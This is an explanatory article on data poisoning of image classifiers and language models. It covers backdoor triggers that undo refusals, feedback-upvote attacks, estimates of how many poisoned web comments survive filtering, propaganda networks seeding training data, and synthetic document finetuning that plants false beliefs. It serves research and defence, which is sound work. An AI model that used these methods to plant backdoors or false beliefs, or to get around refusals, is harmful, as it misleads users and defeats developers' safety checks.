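# Data poisoning of AI training, red-team generators of poisoned data, and adversarial training as a defence

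## What data poisoning and adversarial training are

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model makes mistakes, misbehaves when it meets a hidden signal, or repeats a false claim as true. Adversarial training is a defence that researchers first developed against small malicious changes to a finished model's inputs. The defender repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the correct answer anyway. Researchers have since adapted this method to data poisoning. In one proposed form, the defender runs a second model, called a red-team generator, which keeps producing poisoned data while the main model learns to resist it.

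The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that wrote signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes two cases outside the laboratory. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was meant to learn language from its users and picked up offensive statements. A group of extremists submitted pictures of wheeled portable ovens labelled as Jewish baby strollers to corrupt Google's image search. Most of the research in the survey concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. Work on large language models came later, and a result for one kind of model may not hold for the other.

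### Where training data comes from

An image classifier usually learns from a single set of labelled pictures, which developers often scrape from the web and pay crowd workers to label. A language model is trained in several stages, with data from different suppliers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI.

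In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources, then on a smaller selection of material on mathematics, code and question answering. The public, in effect, supplies this data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can edit Wikipedia, post on Reddit or put a billion tokens of text on a website. Nobody can check a collection of that size by hand.

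A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers next fine-tune it on examples of requests with good responses. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that these examples come from human annotators or AI-assisted pipelines, often through third parties whose honesty the developer cannot fully verify. Olmo 3's 2.1 million fine-tuning examples, as listed in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), include 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and ChatGPT; 7,132 from the volunteer project OpenAssistant; and about 220,000 mathematics exercises written by other language models.

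Then comes training on preferences. Each example holds a prompt x and two answers, y⁺ and y⁻, of which an annotator (or another model) has marked y⁺ as the better. In one common method, developers train a scoring model r, the reward model, to minimise

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score pulls ahead of the other's, so an attacker who swaps the two labels teaches the scorer exactly the wrong lesson. The language model then trains to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the scorer and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.

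*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) argues that anyone on the web can plant text in pretraining data, while attacks on later stages of training assume access that outsiders lack. That seems broadly right, but there is at least one exception. Some developers train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ordinary users, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user with no special access could exploit this. The user writes prompts to which the model sometimes gives the desired false answer by chance, then upvotes that answer. In their experiments, this planted invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news, and the changes reached all users of the model.

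### What attackers want

An availability attack makes the whole model perform badly. In the spam-filter attack of 2008, for example, the attacker sends junk mail containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter trains on this mail as spam and begins sending legitimate messages to the spam folder, until the filter is useless. Such damage is hard to hide because it shows up in routine accuracy checks.

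Targeted poisoning makes the model give a wrong output for one chosen input, without altering that input. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that stays accurate on nearly all signs but mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign. In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of training pictures but leaves their correct labels in place, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

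A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present in the input. For the same classifier, the trigger could be a small sticker. The model would read clean stop signs correctly but read any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign. The attacker therefore has to alter both the training data and the input the model receives in use.

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which showed a refusal of a harmful request. In some refusal examples, they added "I need an honest answer, no games" to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples, about 90, gave an attack success rate (the share of trials in which the model does what the attacker wanted) above 90% on requests with the phrase.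 Preference training on clean data then reduced the rate to nearly zero. But in the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and at most 1% of the preference pairs brought the rate close to 100%, while poisoning the preference pairs alone required 2% to reach that rate. A developer who tests each stage separately could miss this combined effect.

Belief manipulation makes a language model assert or prefer a claim in ordinary use, with no trigger, so everyone who asks about the topic is exposed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that always recommends HP printers over Epson printers. They count the attack as successful if the model gives a higher probability to a response that favours HP than to one that favours Epson, so "belief" here refers to measurable behaviour.

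### The attacker's problem in symbols

Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to misread one stop sign. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, write the task as two nested problems:

min over x_p of L(x_t, y_t, θ(x_p))

where θ(x_p) is the θ that minimises Σ L(x_i, y_i, θ)

The target x_t is the photograph of the stop sign, and y_t is "speed limit", the label the attacker wants the model to give it. The attacker controls only the poison x_p and never alters the photograph. θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and θ(x_p) denotes their values after training on data that includes the poison. L is the loss, which is small when the model gives the stated label a high probability. The sum runs over all training examples, clean and poisoned. In words, the attacker looks for poison such that a model that fits its training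 data well will label this stop sign a speed limit.

Changing the first line gives other attacks. In an availability attack, the attacker maximises the loss on clean pictures. In a backdoor attack, the attacker minimises the sum of the loss for the wrong label on pictures with the trigger and the ordinary loss on clean pictures, so that the model still passes inspection.

The difficult part is θ(x_p), because no simple formula gives the parameters that a modern network will learn from a given poison. The sure way to find them is to train a model on the poison, so each guess at x_p requires a training run. That may be tolerable for a small image classifier. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report that training took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, or roughly $2.75 million at market prices, even with the recipe already settled.

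In principle, an attacker can use calculus instead of guesswork to decide how to change the poison. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for how the trained parameters shift when the poison changes slightly. The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, and for a model of Olmo 3's size that matrix would have about 10²¹ entries. Attackers therefore use approximations, either following only a few steps of training or crafting the poison against a smaller stand-in model and hoping that it transfers. Those who attack language models often skip the optimisation. Zhang and colleagues, for example, wrote dialogues that displayed the behaviour they wanted and inserted them at random places in the pretraining text.

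### Ordinary adversarial training

The older threat leaves the training data alone. Someone takes a finished classifier and changes an input so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives a wrong label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made it practical to train against such inputs, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in its standard form:

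min over θ of E[ max over Δ in S of L(x + Δ, y) ]

x is a training input, y is its correct label, and Δ is a change to the input. E denotes the average over the data, and the loss depends on θ as before. S is the set of changes the defence allows for, and the perturbation budget ε sets its size. For images, ε is usually the most that any single pixel may change. Papers on poisoned language models often use ε for the poisoning rate instead, which is the share of the training data that is poison. The inner part is an attack that finds the permitted change that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer part is training, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss under that change. In practice, the defender alternates between the two. The defender nudges the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, pulls them back if they exceed the budget, repeats this a few times, and then takes an ordinary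 training step on the result with the correct label.

A two-pixel picture is enough to show the effect. Let x = (0.6, 0.4) be a stop sign, and let the classifier multiply each pixel by a weight and add the results. A positive score means "stop" and a negative one "speed limit", and the loss for the correct label is log(1 + e^(−score)). The budget is ε = 0.1 per pixel. Two possible settings of the weights are A = (6, −7) and B = (1, 0). For both, lowering the first pixel by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 does the most damage the budget allows, and gives x + Δ = (0.5, 0.5).

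| Weights | Score on x | Loss on x | Score on x + Δ | Loss on x + Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (6, −7) | 0.8 | 0.371 | −0.5 | 0.974 |
| B = (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.437 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

A has a slightly lower loss on the clean picture, but it misclassifies the worst permitted version of the stop sign as a speed limit and B does not, so adversarial training would produce B rather than A. For a classifier this simple, Goodfellow and colleagues show that the worst change lowers the correct label's score by exactly ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.1 × 13 for A and 0.1 × 1 for B. A real picture has thousands of pixels, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score even when every weight is small.

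Adversarial training partly protects models against attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on handwritten digits altered to fool it from 89.4% to 17.9%. By training against a stronger attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Both results come from small image classifiers. NIST counts adversarial training among the few defences that have held up against attacks on models in use, but notes that it usually lowers accuracy on clean data and requires more computation during training.

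The protection from adversarial training also depends on how well the defender guesses what a real attacker will do, because the defender trains against a stand-in, called the surrogate attack. Geiping and colleagues apply the idea to poisoning with a deliberately strong surrogate attacker, who knows the model's architecture, the training settings and the defence itself, but not the random choices made during training. A harder test of a finished defence is an adaptive attack, which someone designs with full knowledge of that defence. NIST cites one team that used adaptive attacks to get past 13 published defences against use-time attacks. Filters that screen training data for odd-looking examples have a similar weakness, since an attacker who knows what the filter measures can make poison that scores as normal.

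### Why poison is a different problem

In the two-pixel example, the attacker changed the picture from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5). A poisoner instead changes the weights, by tampering with the training data. If the weights shift from (1, 0) to (1, −2), the score of the unaltered stop sign picture falls from 0.6 to −0.2, and the classifier labels it a speed limit sign. Inspecting the picture would not reveal the attack.

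This makes the defender's inner step much harder. Against use-time attacks, the defender can change a pixel, run the current model and measure the damage immediately. The damage from poison appears only after the model has trained on it, and then on a target or trigger that the defender does not know in advance. A poisoned example may have a correct label and seem harmless when the model first receives it. Geiping and colleagues approximate the missing information by making new poisons inside each batch of training data, but any defence of this kind has to predict how the poison will change the model.

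## How poisoned text gets into a training set, and how much is enough

Poisoned text can change a language model only if it is still in the data when training begins. Developers decide which web pages to collect, and their filters discard most of what they collect. An attacker's chance of success therefore depends on how likely a planted text is to reach the training set and how many such texts are needed to change the model. The evidence on both comes from language models.

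### From known sources to the whole web

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, showed that outsiders could tamper with datasets whose sources they knew in advance. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately. If the owner of a listed address stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different content there. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo bad edits, but a dataset copies each article at a single moment, and any bad edit present then stays in the copy.

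Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite that team's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. They put this at about 0.27% of Dolma, a collection of text for training language models, which implies that Wikipedia supplied about 4% of Dolma. Newer collections draw far more on the general web. In Dolma 3, which Olmo 3 trained on, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents, and about 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. An attack on Wikipedia alone would therefore affect very few of the documents in such a collection.

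### The odds that a planted comment survives

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach the ordinary pages in Common Crawl through their comment sections. They split the chance of success into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

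P(injectable) is the share of crawled pages where an outsider can place text. P(captured | injectable) is the share of those pages where the planted text remains after conversion to plain text. The last factor is the share of the remaining pages that pass the developer's filters.

To estimate these factors, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the archived copies with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the software and filters behind Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live websites because that could have harmed the sites' users. The table shows what happens to 100,000 crawled pages in this process.

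| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes rule-based filters for length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the full product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, although an attacker would have to post on every suitable page on the web to poison that much.

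The filters barely distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones because they score whole pages. A 37-word comment hardly changes the score of a long article, so it is kept or removed with the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and the rate for poisoned pages was not significantly different. The team also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this did not significantly improve survival. One comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed the quality filter.

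An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the final collection has to try n/p pages, where p is the inclusion probability. To get 250 documents, a number from experiments by Souly and colleagues, the attacker would have to try 250 ÷ 0.00134, or about 186,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section and would take almost no effort. The attacker would post about 6,300 comments.

That figure is probably too low, because many sites require an account. In the team's breakdown by type of site, only about 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts from unregistered users. If the attacker can use only those pages, and they pass the filters at the same rate as the others, the attacker would have to try about 820,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which they consider within reach of automated posting. However, they could not tell from archived pages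 which sites block bots, and they tested only one set of filters. Large AI companies may crawl and filter the web quite differently.

### What filters and rewriting remove

Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements fail completely as a way to get poisoned text into a training set, even though anyone can pay to place text on thousands of websites at once. An advertisement usually loads only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl saves the page without running that code. Among more than a million advertising slots on archived pages, they found no text advertisements, and about 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. When they visited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does run the code, most of the advertisements appeared, but in sealed frames whose contents the crawler could not read as part of the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, none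 of it written by an advertiser.

Some developers use a language model to rewrite messy web text in cleaner prose before training on it, which is a newer obstacle to poisoning. To test how rewriting affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed every filter, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival rate |
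|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | Both parts | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repetition of the preceding text | The repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful request with a trigger, and a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing keeps a passage's meaning but discards odd strings of characters, so it removes most triggers and nearly all gibberish. A harmful answer without its trigger can still teach the model bad behaviour, but ordinary safety tests are more likely to find that behaviour because it is no longer hidden. False claims in fluent English need no trigger, and about two thirds of them remained after paraphrasing.

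Rewriting training pages is a strong defence against crude backdoors but a weak one against propaganda. If a developer rewrote every page, an attacker who wanted 250 copies of a belief claim to survive would have to try to poison about 285,000 pages instead of 186,000. For the gibberish attack, the attacker would have to try about 15 million.

Graf and colleagues also suggest that developers remove comments before converting a page to plain text, treat pages with open comment forms as less trustworthy, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text that appeared later. Removing comments would stop this particular attack almost entirely, but it would also discard genuine discussion, and it would not remove false claims from the main text of a website that the attacker owns.

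Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for another model to read in full, but reading them does not reliably show how they will affect the trained model's behaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether training on a given dataset would make another model worse, for example more deceptive or sycophantic. On a balanced set of questions, where guessing gives 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A system that combined a model's reading of the data with statistics from earlier training runs reached 69.7%. Its scores also helped a classifier find harmful examples that OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data had missed. Removing the suspicious examples from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, usually improved answers on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open-ended conversation was unclear.

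### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier work measured the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters and let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data. If the required percentage is the same for models of every size, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. The common "Chinchilla-optimal" guideline is about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens of poison.

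Zhang and colleagues trained every size of model on the same amount of text, so their experiments could not show whether the percentage or the absolute number of poisoned documents mattered. Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the two. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and trained each version three times, producing 72 models.

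The poisoned documents planted a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish when it sees a trigger. Each document contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. To test the backdoor, the researchers compared the perplexity of the finished model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 corresponded to visibly garbled output.

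The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million, but this made little difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. At the older rate of 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

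Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may explain why the extra clean text in their training sets does not dilute the poison. The pattern also held during training, with models of different sizes picking up the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents. Applying it to current models is an extrapolation, because Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens are more than 20 times the largest dataset in these experiments. In a set that size, 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about 0.000007% of the total.

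In a smaller set of experiments, the researchers taught Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% of examples. Attack success rates were similar after training on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the percentage.

The attack needed more than 250 poisoned examples when the team packed many of them into the same batch (the group of examples the model processes before each update). In one test, where every example in a poisoned batch was poison, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 examples. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and a crowded batch uses many poisoned examples in a single update.

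The finding also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, except when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They fitted this formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in one of 100,000. With 40, the rates are 85% and 84%, so a hundred times more data makes almost no difference. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, again across datasets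 of 1,000 to 100,000. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls the size of each update, and lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but slowly. After the German backdoor reached nearly 100% success in Pythia, at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining reduced its success rate only gradually, at a speed that depended on how the poison was spread through the data. In the fine-tuning experiments, when all the poison came first, the success rate fell close to zero after 100,000 clean examples. Training directly against the planted behaviour worked much faster. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the success rate below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But a developer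 can prepare such examples only after guessing what the attacker wants.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the full fine-tuning and preference training that a commercial model goes through. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived such training in their models, but backdoors for harmful answers mostly did not.

The pretraining result shows that 250 documents can train a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but not that they can make it state something false. A false claim about a familiar subject is probably harder to implant, because the clean data contains accurate pages on that subject. The trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so no other text trains the model to respond to it differently.

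The estimate of 186,000 pages has the same weakness, because it combines numbers from two different attacks. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment of 37 words is about 50 tokens. If the total amount of poison matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments instead of 250, and would have to try more than 6 million pages. Rewriting also removes gibberish poison.

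### Planting a preference without a trigger

Graf and colleagues also tested belief manipulation by pretraining models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, with about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in statements that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with favourable answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. Poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of tokens.

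A model's score is how often it gives a higher probability to an answer that favours the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without poison scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points higher each poisoned model scored than a clean model of the same size, before and after instruction tuning. This fine-tuning stage teaches a model to follow requests, and its data contained no poison.

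| Parameters | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the highest rate, pretraining shifted every model's score by about 20 points. At the lowest rate, the effect was greater in larger models. This would be expected if the absolute amount of poison matters, because larger models trained on more text and therefore on more poison at the same percentage. The token counts support this explanation. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% both trained on roughly 270,000 tokens of poison, and their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1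 points, although the larger model had trained on 11 times as much text. With ten times as much poison, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Some other pairs of models match less closely, but the results suggest that the finding of Souly and colleagues extends at least partly to preferences.

But the doses were much larger than 250 comments. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even the lowest rate meant about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of average length. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try more than 7 million pages to place that many. The experiments did not look for a minimum, so a smaller dose might also have had some effect.

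Instruction tuning then removed most of the poison's effect, especially in larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. A filter can easily find statements laid out as a labelled conversation between a user and an assistant, so the team also tried plain text without labels. The plain text worked about as well in pretraining, but the largest model showed no effect from it after tuning.

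These results are reassuring about small shifts in preference, but the largest model in the experiment is tiny by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger models. The poison also concerned choices between well-known companies, which are widely discussed elsewhere on the web. Poison about invented facts or obscure topics could have a different effect. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in a popular dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

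### Attempts to poison models on the open web

In January 2026, anonymous activists launched a project called Poison Fountain to poison AI models. They write on its website that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Futurism reports that the project gives website owners links to hide in their pages, which lead AI companies' crawlers to an almost endless supply of computer code with deliberate errors. Poisoning researchers call this an availability attack. According to a source who spoke to The Register, the project's members work for major US AI companies. It is not known how many websites have joined or whether the faulty code gets past developers' filters.

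The Pravda network, which has drawn more attention, is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. It is unrelated to the newspaper Pravda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the development of a multilingual language model, reports that the network had more than 190 sites and published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Several research groups believe that the network publishes more for AI systems than for human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. The researchers who coined that term were more cautious about motive. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they wrote of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat Russian claims.

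Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, an archive that developers draw on. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that it held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those 40,000 articles are a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, but far more than the 250 documents used in the gibberish experiments. The network's material can also spread indirectly. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles cited the network's sites as sources.

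A page in Common Crawl may still never reach a model, because developers apply their own filters. The TildeOpen developers, for example, removed the Pravda network's sites from their training data by name. Other campaigns have failed by accident. DFRLab also looked for Glassbridge, a network of websites that Chinese public relations firms use to distribute state media. Many of its pages were in Common Crawl, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text, because the text loads only when a browser runs the page's code. The advertisements in the tests by Graf and colleagues failed for the same reason.

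### Effects on real models

Many of the best-known examples of AI poisoning work through web search rather than training. Chatbots often search the web before they answer, so a false page can affect an answer as soon as a search engine finds it. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours, too soon for any of them to have trained on it.

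Search also explains a case from June 2026, in which members of a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI posted that President Trump had died of rabies. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated the story for a while and then stopped. Search may also explain the results of a widely cited audit in which ten chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. A developer can block a website from search results in minutes, but text that a model has already learned from is much harder to remove.

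To look for effects of training alone, DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, without access to search. When given the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the article almost exactly. Common Crawl had copied the article at least 17 times that year. The article, or copies of it, therefore almost certainly reached the training data. The test does not show that the model would assert the claim when a user asks about it.

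The same method found no trace of a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. It could not settle the question about the Pravda network because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles appeared. There is good evidence that the network tries to influence AI systems and that chatbots have found its pages through search, but no direct evidence that it has changed a model through training.

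The strongest evidence that propaganda affects trained models concerns state media, which governments were publishing for human readers long before chatbots existed. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched for state media in FineWeb, a public collection of quality-filtered web text. State-backed outlets, including independent broadcasters such as the BBC, supplied 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur pages. A campaign that would be a negligible share of the English training text could therefore be a noticeable share in a smaller language.

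The balance of a training set can also shift without any attack. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets' share of the English state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the last steep rise, which began in late 2024, to publishers starting to block crawlers. Independent outlets blocked them far more often than government-controlled ones did.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connected such text to what models write. In CulturaX, another public training collection, 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, contained passages that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this material 3% to 10% of the time, so they had probably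 trained on it. Nine people also compared commercial models' Chinese and English answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions, without knowing which language each answer came from. They rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases. This gap could have other causes, since Chinese and English writing about China differ in many ways besides state control.

The same team tested the cause directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on state-coordinated Chinese media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. However, the model saw these documents close together at the end of its training. An attacker's text on the open web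 would be scattered among billions of other pages, and the model would still go through instruction tuning afterwards.

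## How planted text becomes a false belief

Waight and colleagues showed that a few thousand documents can change a model's answers, but the change may be shallow. A model that repeats a false claim only when asked about it directly is a smaller problem than one that also reasons from the claim and defends it when challenged. This distinction applies to language models, since an image classifier makes no claims about the world.

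### What it means for a model to believe something

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats belief as a matter of degree. It defines belief depth as how closely a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary pretraining. The paper tests whether the model uses the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it, keeps to the claim under scrutiny, and represents the claim internally the way it represents true statements.

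One of the planted claims is that cakes should bake at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C). The table shows how the tests apply to it.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Direct question | State the right temperature for a cake, or choose between 350 °F and 450 °F |
| Comparison | Read a full account of each version and decide which is more likely to be true |
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a recipe |
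| Causal implications | Describe safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen |
| Fermi estimate (a back-of-the-envelope calculation) | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment |
| Self-scrutiny | Answer after a warning that its training included something false |
| Critique | Find the error in a text that recommends 450 °F |
| Debate | Answer a second model that argues against 450 °F over four turns |

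A third model, Claude 4 Sonnet, classifies each answer as fitting either the false version or the true one. The researchers leave out answers that don't clearly fit either, so each score is the share of the remaining answers that agree with the planted claim.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Slocum and colleagues plant a claim using synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. They begin with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds, including supporting evidence and consequences. In the description for the cake example, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter.

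A language model then lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes the documents, and revises each one to remove inconsistencies and strengthen the message. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Writing them costs about $80 per claim with Claude Haiku 3.5 and about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

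Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up the claim where it is irrelevant. One model, which had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in healthcare policy. To reduce this, the researchers mix in 40,000 ordinary web documents. They also put a short tag at the start of each planted document and do not train the model to produce the tag. The model learns to write about the claim when the tag is present. It mentions the claim less often elsewhere but still learns the content.

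Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model with 70 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. The team planted 24 claims, one at a time, from four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: conflicts with basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |
| Subtle: sounds plausible but is technically wrong | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
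| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

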